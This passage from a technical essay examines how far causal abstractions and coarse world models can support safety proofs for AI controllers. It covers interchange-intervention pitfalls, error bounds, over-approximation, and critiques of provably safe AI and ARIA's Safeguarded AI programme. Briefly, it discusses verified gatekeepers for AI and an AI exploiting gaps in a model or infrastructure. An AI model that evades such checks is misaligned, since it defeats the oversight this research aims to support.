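This gives the same outputs as before. We now recode the two heater neurons as D and the second heater's setting. Copying D from the source run, where it is 2, into the base run sets the heaters to 6 and 4 and gives an output of 30. This matches the algorithm's prediction of 4 × 4 + 2 × 2 + 10 = 30. Both algorithms would score 100% on this layer, although their intermediate steps differ.

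Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a far more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the state map can be any reversible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. The main ones are that different inputs produce different values in each layer, and that for every layer and every output, some values of that layer make the later layers produce that output.

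If every input produces a distinct pattern of neuron values in a layer, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from that pattern and compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm uses. When the researcher swaps that value, the map can choose neuron values that make the later layers produce the predicted answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, while the network only encodes the inputs and produces the outputs.

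The problem also appears in their experiments, which used untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The random models can't do this, but with flexible maps, the researchers reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that can.

The usual defence is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This makes the test much harder to pass, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumption is not part of the definition of causal abstraction. A linear map will miss anything a network stores nonlinearly, but if the researcher allows more complicated maps to find it, there is no obvious point at which to stop. Even linear maps can fit more than one algorithm, as the example with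 the two heaters shows.

Work from 2026 partly addresses this problem. Méloux and colleagues found that tests are better when they also disturb the fine variables that the coarse model ignores, because a match is then less likely to occur by accident. But someone could still fit a flexible map that passes such a test. Lorenz and Tull require the recoding of the fine variables to be reversible, but this doesn't rule out the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which are already reversible.

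A control experiment is more useful than testing on new inputs, which can reveal that a map has memorised its examples but not that it has learned to carry out the algorithm itself. In the control, the researcher fits the same kind of map, with the same effort, to a network with random weights and to deliberately wrong algorithms. If these also score 100%, the original score is not evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm. If they score 55% and the trained network scores 95%, the difference must come from something the network learned.

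The objection matters less when the meaning of the coarse variables is fixed before fitting begins. Dyer and colleagues' surrogate has to predict the number of infected people, and no recoding can change what counts as infected. The same is true of a mean temperature. A world model that predicts measurable quantities is therefore less vulnerable to the objection than an explanation of a neural network. That advantage disappears if the world model's variables are the internal values of a trained network, such as the 64 numbers in the coloured digits test. A verifier could then prove something about those numbers without anyone being sure what they represent.

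### What a passed test implies about untried interventions

If the coarse model gets all of n randomly drawn interventions right, then with 95% confidence it fails on fewer than about 3/n of the interventions from the same distribution. With a thousand interventions, that puts the failure rate below about 0.3%. This bound doesn't extend to interventions from another distribution, and an agent that chooses its own actions need not follow the distribution used in the test.

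To say anything about every intervention, we need to know something about how the system behaves between the tests. In the unequal store, the rule "3.5 × mean heating" has an error that changes by at most a quarter of a degree when either heater changes by one unit. Suppose the owner knows this limit and tests all 121 pairs of whole-number settings. The largest error in the tests is 2.5 degrees. Every other setting is within half a unit of a tested one on each heater, so the error there is at most

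2.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.75 degrees

This is a guarantee for every setting, including untested ones. But with ten heaters, a grid with the same spacing would need about 26 billion tests. The guarantee would also fail if a safety switch turned a heater off at some setting between two tests, because the error could jump there.

Knowing more about a system reduces the number of tests needed. If the owner knows that the rooms respond linearly and stay as they are with both heaters off, two exact measurements, one for each heater, determine the effect of every setting. Most of what a test implies about untried interventions comes from such knowledge, which the modeller has to justify separately, for instance from physics. Comparable knowledge is usually unavailable for a system of people. A plain neural network could not learn what a lockdown does from data on a thousand epidemics without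 one.

Anyone who has to judge a fitted abstraction can look for these warning signs:

- **One generator for everything.** The same procedure produced the fitting and test interventions, and no complete kind of intervention was held back.
- **Only an average.** The results don't include the worst case, or say whether the coarse model ranks the options in the right order.
- **No trivial baseline.** Nobody has checked how well a model that ignores the intervention would score.
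- **Success with the wrong target.** The same fitting procedure also works on a random network or a false algorithm.
- **A state map more complicated than the coarse model.** The map may be doing the calculation that the coarse model is supposed to explain.
- **Settings chosen on the test data.** The reported version is the best of many, and there is no fresh test of it.
- **Rival models that fit equally well.** Another coarse model passes the same tests but disagrees about an action that matters.

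## Carrying a safety proof from the coarse model to the fine one

Suppose the owner of the store knows how wrong the coarse model can be, and a verifier has proved that the controller's actions almost never cause harm in that model. Carrying this result over to the fine model takes one more short argument, but each way the two models differ either weakens the conclusion or makes the proof harder.

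### From exact agreement to a bound on harm

Let H be the set of harmful fine states and H′ the set of harmful coarse states. Assume that the agreement condition holds for action i, and that the coarse state decides whether there is harm, so that v is in H exactly when τ(v) is in H′. Then

P_fine(H under i) = P_fine(τ(v) in H′ under i) = P_coarse(H′ under ω(i))

The first step uses the assumption about harm. The second sums the agreement condition over all states in H′. If the verifier has proved that the last probability is at most 0.001, the first probability is at most 0.001 too.

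Sometimes the coarse state doesn't determine whether there is harm, as when the limit applies to each room but the coarse state gives only the mean rise. The verifier can then count a coarse state as harmful if at least one of the fine states that map to it is harmful. The first "=" becomes "≤", and the conclusion still follows, but the proof must rule out more coarse states.

The equation covers one action at a time. If the controller picks among several actions regardless of context, its probability of harm is an average over those actions, so it can't exceed that of the worst one. If the controller's choice depends on the context, as with the one that watches the wind, the two models must agree in every context for the proof to carry over.

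When the two distributions of coarse outcomes differ, we need a distance between them. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the differences over single outcomes:

TV(p, q) = max over events A of |p(A) − q(A)| = ½·Σ |p(w) − q(w)|

Harm is one of these events. If the distance is at most ε for the action in question, then

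P_fine(harm) ≤ P_coarse(harm) + ε

With a proven probability of 0.001 and an ε of 0.01, the bound is 0.011. A better proof in the coarse model could lower it only to 0.01, because the rest comes from ε. Showing that harm has a probability below one in a million therefore requires an ε below one in a million as well.

One way to get such an ε is to run both models in matched contexts. If their coarse outcomes differ in at most a fraction ε of contexts, the total variation distance is at most ε. But a tester who relies on this test alone needs about three million matches in a row for each action to be 95% confident that the fraction is below one in a million.

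Rare harm is easier to handle with a bound on ratios. If the fine model never gives a coarse outcome more than twice the probability that the coarse model gives it, then a harm proven to have probability at most 0.001 in the coarse model has probability at most 0.002 in the fine one. But the coarse model must then give a positive probability to everything that can happen, including events nobody has seen.

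### Leaving a margin

Total variation, like the Jensen-Shannon distance, is poorly suited to temperatures because it ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If we know instead that the two coarse states are never more than α apart, the verifier has to prove that the predicted coarse state is more than α from every harmful one. If the mean rise must not exceed L, it is enough to prove that the predicted rise is at most L − α.

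In the unequal store, the rule "3.5 × mean heating" is wrong by at most 2.5 degrees. Suppose that the mean rise must not exceed 30 degrees. A verifier that ignores the error would accept any mean heating up to 30/3.5, or about 8.57. Heaters at 10 and 7.14 have that mean, and they warm the building by 30.7 degrees. With a margin of 2.5, the condition is

3.5 × mean heating ≤ 27.5

and the cap on the mean heating falls to about 7.86.

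This is more cautious than necessary. The error reaches 2.5 degrees only at a mean heating of 5, where the building is nowhere near the limit. Above 5, the heaters can't differ as much, because neither goes higher than 10. If m is the mean heating, the error is then at most (10 − m)/2, and the condition becomes

3.5·m + (10 − m)/2 ≤ 30

which holds up to m = 8.33. No higher cap would be safe, since heaters at 10 and 6.67 warm the building by exactly 30 degrees.

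Only underestimates matter for an upper limit. In this store, the rule "4 × mean heating" can be 5 degrees too high but is never too low, so it needs no margin.

| Condition in the coarse model | Highest mean heating | Safe for every split? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5·m ≤ 30 | 8.57 | no |
| 4·m ≤ 30 | 7.50 | yes |
| 3.5·m + 2.5 ≤ 30 | 7.86 | yes |
| 3.5·m + (10 − m)/2 ≤ 30 | 8.33 | yes |

The rule that is right on average gives a higher safe cap than the pessimistic rule, even with the constant margin applied. Making the error bound depend on the action removes most of the remaining loss.

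Sometimes an error is usually small but has no useful maximum. In that case a margin β and a probability work together:

P_fine(harm) ≤ P_coarse(within β of harm) + P(error ≥ β)

This holds because, when the fine outcome is harmful, either the error is at least β or the coarse outcome is within β of harm. If we know only that the average error is 0.1 degrees, the last term can be as large as 0.1/β. With a margin of 2.5 degrees, that is a probability of up to 4%. Getting it down to one in a million would take a margin of 100,000 degrees. To prove that an event is rare, we also need to know how the errors are spread around the average.

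### What a Jensen-Shannon error implies about rare harm

Many papers in this field report the Jensen-Shannon distance, so a verifier has to convert it. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on cheaper testing of machine-learning models, proves the general shape of the relation for the square of this distance. The square is at least proportional to the square of the total variation distance, and at most proportional to the total variation distance itself. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences* (2015) gives the exact lower limit. Restated for a Jensen-Shannon distance D with natural logarithms and a total variation distance ε, it is

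D² ≥ ½·[(1 + ε)·ln(1 + ε) + (1 − ε)·ln(1 − ε)]

Calculating ε from a reported error requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Zennaro and colleagues don't state theirs in the example of the two laboratories, but their error of 0.385 is correct only for natural logarithms; base 2 would give 0.463. Putting D = 0.385 into the formula gives an ε of up to 0.53. Someone who wrongly assumed base 2 would get 0.445 and think the guarantee stronger than it is.

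With an ε of 0.53, a proof that harm has a probability of 0.001 in the coarse model shows only that its probability is below 0.531 in the fine one. Using the proven probability itself gives a slightly tighter bound, but even if the coarse model gives harm a probability of exactly zero, an error of 0.385 is still compatible with a true probability of about 0.37.

A smaller Jensen-Shannon distance, such as 0.01, limits the total variation distance to at most 0.014. If the coarse model gives harm a probability of zero, the limit is tighter, and the true probability of harm can be at most about 0.0003. This is because the Jensen-Shannon distance rises sharply when something happens that one model rules out. The distance can therefore be useful for safety, but only if it is about forty times smaller than in the laboratory example.

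### Average errors don't bind a controller that searches

All of these bounds need an error that holds for the action the controller actually takes. Many methods for fitting an abstraction report an average over test actions instead. If E is the average error and the test chooses action a with probability q, then

error of a ≤ E/q

and nothing in the average excludes equality, since the error could be zero everywhere else. With a thousand equally likely actions and an average total variation distance of 0.001, one action may have a distance of 1. The coarse model could call that action perfectly safe when it always causes harm.

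In the unequal store, the average error over the 121 pairs of whole-number settings is about 0.91 degrees. That average alone would allow an error of 110 degrees at a single pair. We know the maximum is 2.5 degrees only from the equations.

Even when the average error is zero, the models can disagree about some interventions. Felekis and colleagues prove that if the total error is zero, the models agree "q-almost surely", where q is here the distribution over interventions. The exceptions can be any set of interventions with probability zero under q. If the tests draw heater settings uniformly from all values between 0 and 10, each individual setting has probability zero. Guaranteeing agreement at a particular setting therefore requires another condition, such as a limit on how fast the error changes between settings.

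A controller that chooses the action with the best predicted result tends to end up in such gaps, as it would with the epidemic surrogates. One remedy is to limit how selective the controller can be. If it is never more than ten times as likely as the test to choose any action, its average error is at most 10·E. A controller that draws at random from the tenth of the test actions with the best predicted results meets this condition. It loses some performance because it can't always choose the single best action, and the bound still limits only its average error over many draws.

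### When the best action changes in translation

People may also use a coarse model to help choose actions. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) studies this with two models of one decision problem. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees a reward, without knowing each action's average reward in advance. Here the actions are interventions in a causal model, and the reward is one of its variables.

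The bound combines two errors. The first, e, is the usual abstraction error for the reward, taken for the worst action. The second, s, is the amount by which the state map itself changes the rewards. Both use the Wasserstein distance because it limits the difference between average rewards. An action's average reward in the fine model differs from that of its translation in the coarse model by at most e + s.

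Even an exact abstraction, with e equal to zero, can change which action is best. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 0.6 and 1 in the fine model. Action A always leads to the middle outcome, while action B leads to the best outcome half of the time and to the worst otherwise. A is better, with an average of 0.6 against 0.5. Now suppose the coarse model keeps the order and probabilities of the outcomes but values the middle one at 0.4. The agreement condition still holds exactly, but B is now better, with an average of 0.5 against 0.4.

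Zennaro and colleagues also give an example in which a symmetric model allows the labels of both actions and outcomes to be swapped. The best action then translates into the worst one, again with no abstraction error. They consider this case unlikely in practice, and it cannot occur if the state map preserves the order of rewards. If harm means the same thing in both models, the swap also violates the safety proof's condition that the coarse state determines whether there is harm. The first example is a bigger problem if the specification limits average damage, because the coarse model must then preserve amounts as well as events.

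To keep the best action, it is enough that e + s is at most half the gap between that action and the next best. In the example with A and B, the gap is 0.1 and s alone is 0.2, so the condition fails by a wide margin.

The paper compares three ways to use what was learned in the fine model to solve the coarse problem. The learner can copy the best action, but this fails permanently if that action isn't the best after translation. It can copy every action that the fine learner took and observe the coarse rewards directly, but it may waste trials on a poor coarse action if many fine actions translate into it. Or it can take over the estimated average rewards, allow for the errors, and discard actions that can't be the best, which requires knowing the abstraction error. In a test on a model of online advertising derived from Adobe data, these methods did better than learning the coarse problem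 from scratch.

A safety engineer usually wants to go in the other direction, from the cheap model to the expensive one. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems*, show how much of the coarse ranking to trust. Translating the best fine action can cost it up to e + s, and the coarse favourite can look better than it is by the same amount. The best fine action therefore translates into one whose coarse reward is within

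2·(e + s)

of the highest. Their method tries all the coarse actions, keeps those within this distance of the best, and searches only the corresponding fine actions.

Dyer and colleagues tested the method on an epidemic spread over several regions, where the learner had to choose which community to lock down. The coarse model merged communities and took longer time steps. With 20 coarse runs before 100 fine ones, the method lost less reward than a direct search when the threshold was small enough. The best community happened to be in the best coarse group, so a low threshold seldom excluded it. In general, a threshold below 2·(e + s) is not guaranteed to keep the best option, and they acknowledge that the right value may be unknown.

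Ranking actions with the coarse model and checking them with the fine one is attractive because a mistake in the ranking wastes time but doesn't reduce safety, as long as the final decision is based on the fine model. But this method selects actions by their average reward, and an action with a high average can still have a small chance of causing disaster. The verifier would have to bound the probability of harm separately.

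Merging states can also remove good options. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) constructs a case with two states that need different actions. The right action reaches the goal with probability 2δ, and the wrong one never does. After each failed attempt, the agent is equally likely to be in either state, regardless of what happened before. An agent that can't tell the states apart therefore picks the right action half the time and succeeds with probability δ at each step, whatever it remembers and however it randomises. If δ is 0.01, the merged states differ by only 0.02 in total variation, and their immediate rewards don't distinguish them. The success rate still halves, because an error that is small compared with 1 can be as large as the probability of success.

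### Errors over many steps

A controller acts again and again, and each prediction starts from the last one. Suppose the coarse model adds an error of at most 0.1 at every step, and the system multiplies any existing error by a factor r. The total after n steps is then at most

0.1·(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

| Factor r | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.99 | below 1 |
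| 1 | 1 | 5 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 1.59 | 116.4 | grows exponentially |

The same error per step can therefore be harmless or ruinous, depending on how much of it the system carries into later steps, which a one-step test doesn't measure. In the hourly version of the equal store, the mean keeps three quarters of its rise from one hour to the next, so it also keeps three quarters of any error. An error of 0.1 degrees each hour never adds up to more than 0.4 degrees, so the owner can use a fixed margin of 0.4 degrees for as long as the store is open.

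The error in the probability of harm can grow with the number of steps. If the two models' distributions over the next coarse state differ by at most ε in total variation at every step, the models can be coupled so that their coarse states agree for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The probability of harm within n steps can then differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is roughly nε when nε is small. With ε = 0.001, this bound reaches 0.63 after a thousand steps. The bound doesn't improve even if the effect of earlier errors on the state fades, because harm that has already occurred still counts.

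*REBA* (2026), a method for planning when the agent sees only part of the state, shows what such a guarantee looks like. It starts with the probability that a plan succeeds in the abstract model and subtracts three terms: one for the chance that learning failed, one for errors in the learned model and one for abstraction. The last term is

2·√(H·L·ε_map)

where H is the number of steps, L measures how sharply the transition probabilities change between nearby states, and ε_map is the distance between a state and the representative that stands for it. With 100 steps and L equal to 1, ε_map has to be 0.000025 or less to keep this term below 0.1. The square root makes small errors expensive to remove, since halving the term takes four times the precision.

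The bound on the error per step must also hold for every fine state that maps to the coarse one, because past actions determine which of them the system is in. If the first room lost heat more slowly than the second, for example, the current mean rise would no longer determine the mean rise an hour later. A controller that always used the first heater would keep most of the warmth in that room, and a coarse model fitted to evenly heated rooms would underestimate the mean rise every hour. If the heaters were used at random, the errors might cancel instead.

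### Including every outcome instead of matching it

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program or a machine meets its specification, usually asks less of a coarse model. The model doesn't have to predict the right outcome. It has to give a set of outcomes that contains the right one. If R(j) is the set that the coarse model allows after the coarse intervention j, the requirement is

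τ(Fine(u, i)) is in R(ω(i)) for every context u and every allowed intervention i

If R(ω(i)) contains no harmful state, i can't cause harm in the fine model. The set may contain outcomes that never occur. These extra outcomes can make the verifier reject a safe action, but not accept a dangerous one. Engineers call such a model an over-approximation and call a method sound if it never accepts a dangerous action.

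The unequal store has an exact version. For each mean heating m, we can work out the lowest and the highest mean rise over all the ways to split it:

- for m up to 5, from 3·m to 4·m
- for m above 5, from 4·m − 5 to 3·m + 5

With the limit at 30, every split is safe up to 8.33 and none is safe above 8.75. Between those values, safety depends on the split. The interval model gives the same cap as the best margin because both use the same worst case.

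The interval model also handles an action that had no translation before. Setting only the first heater to 10 leaves the mean heating anywhere from 5 to 10. The interval model takes this whole range as input and gives a mean rise between 15 and 35 degrees. The true range is 20 to 35, so the lower bound is 5 degrees too low, but the interval still contains every possible value.

For systems that run over time, the standard tool is a simulation relation, which pairs fine states with coarse ones and meets three conditions. Every starting state of the fine model has a partner among the starting states of the coarse model. Whenever a fine state can move to another, each of its partners can move to a partner of the new state. Harmful fine states have only harmful partners. We can therefore match any path to harm in the fine model, step by step, with a path to harm in the coarse one. So if no path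 in the coarse model leads to harm, none does in the fine model.

Moves can be copied only from the fine model to the coarse one. A coarse path may have no counterpart in the fine model, so a proof that the coarse taxi can reach a charging station doesn't show that the real one can. If moves can be copied both ways, the relation is a bisimulation, and claims about both safety and reachability carry over.

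Abstract interpretation produces over-approximations by calculating with sets of values instead of single ones, and rounding outwards where necessary. If both heaters are between 4 and 6, the formula (4·X1 + 3·X2)/2 gives a mean rise between 14 and 21. The equivalent formula 3.5·m + (X1 − X2)/4 gives 13.5 to 21.5. Both ranges are sound, but the second is wider because the calculation treats m and X1 − X2 as unrelated, although they depend on the same heaters. Much of the skill in this method is in tracking such relations without keeping all the detail.

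Sets can also be used to prove safety for all time. In the hourly equal store, suppose the mean heating never exceeds 7.5. A mean rise between 0 and 30 is then still in that interval an hour later, since 0.75 × 30 + 7.5 = 30, so it never leaves. If the equation can be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees each hour, the same argument works as long as the mean heating never exceeds 7.4.

Approximate bisimulation adds a margin to this idea. Paired states are at most α apart, and each model can match the other's moves without the distance exceeding α. For the hourly store with an error of 0.1, an α of 0.4 works because 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.4. For a system that multiplies errors by 1.1, no α works because the distance always grows.

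### Probabilities as intervals, or as an opponent's choice

Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to decision problems with random outcomes in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*. Their running example is an electric taxi that must deliver a passenger before its battery runs out. The example has 93 states on a 3 by 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 by 100 grid. They look for the smallest combinations of facts, such as a low battery, that are enough to cause a good or bad result, and merge states with the same causes.

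States merged into one group may have different transition probabilities, and the paper compares three ways to handle this. The first takes a weighted average of the probabilities, which gives an ordinary decision problem but doesn't protect against the worst state in a group. The second replaces each probability with an interval that covers its values for all the states in the group. The third turns the problem into a game in which an opponent chooses which original state the system is in.

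The game can give tighter bounds than the intervals. Suppose one state in a group has a 10% chance of a flat battery and no chance of a traffic jam, while another has no chance of a flat battery and a 10% chance of a jam. The intervals allow a state with both risks at 10%, but in the game the opponent has to choose one of the two real states, so it can't combine the risks. Schmidt and colleagues report that the game led to the best performance overall. On several standard problems, small abstractions gave policies that were close to the best possible.

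Their method has to analyse the entire fine model before it can merge any states, so it doesn't yet save the work that an abstraction should save. They propose finding the causes in a small version of a problem and using them to group the states of a larger one, and their tests suggest that this often works. If someone builds the intervals from the larger model itself, a bad grouping would only make them wide and need not make the result unsafe.

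### Bounds too loose to use

An over-approximation can be sound and still permit nothing. In the invented formula for heart disease, suppose the specification limits the risk to 10%. The usual diet gives a total cholesterol of 170 and a risk of exactly 10%. But an LDL of 140 and an HDL of 30 also add up to 170, and they give a risk of 16%. A verifier that uses only the total therefore can't approve even the present value. Its refusal is correct, but it doesn't help a doctor choose a diet.

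Counterexample-guided refinement adds detail only where the proof fails. The verifier starts with a very coarse model and looks for a path to harm. If it finds one, someone checks whether that path also exists in the fine model. If it does, the danger is real. Otherwise, the path shows which distinction the coarse model lacks, and the modeller adds that distinction and tries again.

Suppose the wiring in the unequal store keeps the heaters within one unit of each other, and the owner asks for a mean heating of 8.5. The interval model doesn't permit this setting because it allows for heaters at 10 and 7, which would warm the building by 30.5 degrees. The wiring makes that pair impossible. Once the coarse model includes the limit on the difference, the highest possible rise at a mean of 8.5 is 3.5 × 8.5 + 0.25 = 30 degrees, so the model permits the setting.

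Refinement is not guaranteed to stop before it reaches the fine model, and every check needs access to that model. If the check takes too long, or nobody has the fine model, the verifier can neither confirm nor dismiss an objection. The safe response is to refuse the action, but if the system refuses too often, its owner will be tempted to switch the verifier off.

Over-approximation nevertheless works better than measured error when harm must be very rare. It can show that harm is impossible in the fine model, with no ε to add. If the set of outcomes is incomplete, but the system produces an outcome outside it with probability at most δ, the probability of harm is at most δ. Measured error suits frequent, moderate losses, where an average is meaningful and a few mistakes are tolerable.

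## Judging a world model of physical and social reality

Every bound on harm so far compares the coarse model with a fine model that someone has written down. Nobody has a complete fine model of a real building, town or economy. The owner of the store can calculate how far the rule "3.5 × mean heating" departs from the unequal store's equations, but those equations are a guess about air, walls and a draughty window, so a safety proof about the building also needs evidence that the guess is good.

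### When the world takes the place of the fine model

An experiment is an agreement check with the world in place of the fine model. The state map becomes a measurement procedure, such as averaging the readings of thermometers at fixed places. The intervention map becomes a rule for which physical actions count as "set the mean heating to 5". The experimenter carries out one of these actions, measures the result and compares it with the coarse model's prediction.

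This check is weaker than comparing two models, because a modeller can rerun the same context with a different intervention, while in the world each context happens only once. Experiments can therefore compare probabilities, as an exact transformation requires, but they can't establish agreement in every context. A randomised trial in the windy store would not show what a controller that watches the wind can do, unless somebody also recorded the wind.

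A chain of intermediate models can extend what the experiments cover. Suppose an engineer has an air-flow simulator of the store. Errors in the mean rise add up along the chain, so the rule's error against the building is at most its error against the simulator plus the simulator's own error. The engineer can calculate the first term, which might be 2.5 degrees, but needs trials to estimate the second. If the simulator was within 1 degree of the thermometers in every trial, and the thermometers are accurate to 0.2 degrees, the rule was within 3.7 degrees of the truth in those trials. For other settings, the owner still has to assume that the simulator stays equally accurate, but that assumption is about air flow, which physicists understand well.

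Physical theory sometimes gives a bound without any detailed model. Suppose the heaters deliver at most 4 kilowatts in total, and warming the store's air, walls and stock by one degree takes 2 megajoules. An hour at full power adds 14.4 megajoules, so the mean temperature can't rise by more than 7.2 degrees, however the air moves. The bound assumes no other source of heat, and it doesn't limit the temperature of any one corner.

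The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives an example of the same kind in the comments on Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A weight on an ideal spring keeps its total energy E, so its displacement never exceeds √(2E/k), where k is the spring's stiffness. We can calculate this limit without simulating the motion. With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, it is 10 centimetres. Another commenter doubts that a complex neural network has any such simple law.

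Participants in the same discussion disagree about how far down a chain of models can reach. Omohundro cites the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that known particle physics and general relativity account for everything in everyday life. One commenter adds that physicists know how this theory reduces to quantum chemistry, and how that reduces to fluid and solid mechanics, with a known accuracy at each step. Another replies that the approximations differ between applications, and that engineers mostly use measurements made at the higher level and overbuild to suppress effects they can't model. In this commenter's view, someone who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure.

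These positions are more compatible than they sound. An exact fine model of water may exist, but if nobody can run it, a verifier can't use it. The verifier needs an error bound for each link in the chain and a list of the interventions for which that bound holds. A biased link can still be useful if the direction of its error is known, because the verifier then needs a margin on only one side. For example, the commenter who defends the chain mentions a standard method in materials science that always underestimates the band gap, a property of semiconductors.

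When neither theory nor experiment can settle a question, the modeller has to write down an assumption, such as "nobody brings another heater into the store". An assessor can then dispute the assumption, or ask for a lock on the door to help ensure that it holds.

### What the proposals require of a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every potential future effect relevant to the safety specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 0, there is no world model, only assumptions implicit in the training data.

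| Level | World model | What connects it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | its training data |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models | a test of whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | causal models, perhaps machine-generated | a full audit by human experts |
| 4 | models verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | a proof, and the evidence for the laws |
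| 5 | none: the specification must hold in every possible world | nothing is needed |

Level 4 is the only one that comes with an abstraction condition, which appears in a footnote. Let f be the fine system's dynamics, g the coarse system's, and a the relation that links each fine state to the coarse states that may stand for it. Read from left to right, the condition is

f, then a ⪯ a, then g

The natural reading is that running the fine system for a step and then translating gives a result contained in what one gets by translating first and then running the coarse system. This is the agreement condition with "is contained in" instead of "equals", so it is a form of over-approximation. The condition has no error term. The dynamics don't take an action as input, so a verifier would have to impose the condition separately for each action or count the AI as part of the system.

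Their formal definition of a world model does include actions. It assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next, but it doesn't require the set to contain what actually happens.

Another footnote comes closest to an error bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Dalrymple and colleagues offer this as a very simple example, and the user has to supply ε. An AI system that acts once a second takes a million steps in under twelve days. To keep that bound at 99% for that long, ε would have to be about one in a hundred million, far smaller than tests of a model of human behaviour could establish.

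They also acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that we have to infer from data. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and suggest combining rigorous models of the engineered parts with weaker models of the social ones.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) are more confident in *Provably safe systems*, where they write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". They say that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, but their open problems include a key missing step, which is to bound the error of the approximation and turn it into bounds on behaviour. They suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use, but give no bound themselves.

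They also use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This argument is reasonable for a computer whose every possible state is in the model. But for a coarse model of the world, a missing proof may only mean that the model allows events that can't happen. A proof also doesn't rule out harm through something the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

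### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme to build tools for this kind of verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* and its updates show that the programme has changed course twice. In 2024, it set out to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in critical domains, many of them physical. These demonstrations were meant to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

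In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the director, explained why he had cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning work. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop. The £18 million set aside for the second phase went to the mathematical tools instead.

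ARIA then dropped a planned call for proposals on controlling physical systems and moved the focus to cybersecurity, although existing projects on physical systems continue. Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In the new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Another ARIA call takes proposals quarterly, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

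The new thesis contains neither an abstraction condition nor a bound on model error, though it calls for languages that can express several kinds of uncertainty and monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. Its long-term list of applications still includes power grids, supply chains and epidemics. For scientific models of the climate or the economy, it says the work may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency". Consistency is a realistic aim, but a much weaker one than correctness. For example, the rival model of the equal store, which assumed that no heat passes between the rooms, was consistent with every undisturbed day on record but was wrong as soon as someone changed one heater.

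The programme has moved to cybersecurity, where the fine model exists because a program's code is available in full. ARIA gives urgency and the speed of AI progress as its reasons for the move, and doesn't say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. Still, success with software would be little evidence that anyone can build an adequate world model of a town.

### Objections to precise world models, and the replies

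Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, and models of the world are only rough approximations. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, his example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis, software accounts for only a fifth of the risk, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other four fifths.

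He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. In his view, predicting precisely whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a whole human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data for such a simulation are also missing, since one multi-year project mapped about a millionth of one brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one such proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

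One reply is that the proposals are narrower than this. A commenter on the post points out that a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens doesn't require a simulated body. It only has to recognise those pathogens, which is feasible. But the proof then covers only those pathogens, and the synthesiser may still make a new one. Dickson's objection still applies to a more ambitious version that Dalrymple and colleagues also describe, whose world model relates molecular structure to disease in general.

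Omohundro replies that we can design systems to be provably safe, as engineers do with bridges. Engineers have precise rules and know when they apply, and a computer could certify that a design follows them. He is right about bridges, but the certificate would show only that the design follows the rules. Confidence in the rules themselves came partly from failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Advanced AI has no comparable record, and we should not want to acquire one through similar failures.

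A programmer in the discussion distinguishes protecting a system from showing that it harms nothing else, which seems to me the most useful distinction. Proving that a program resists attack is difficult but feasible if current methods keep improving. Proving that the same program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a model of every server it might contact. Omohundro answers that he aims to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks, which is the feasible task. He concedes that an AI hiding outside that infrastructure could be a huge problem.

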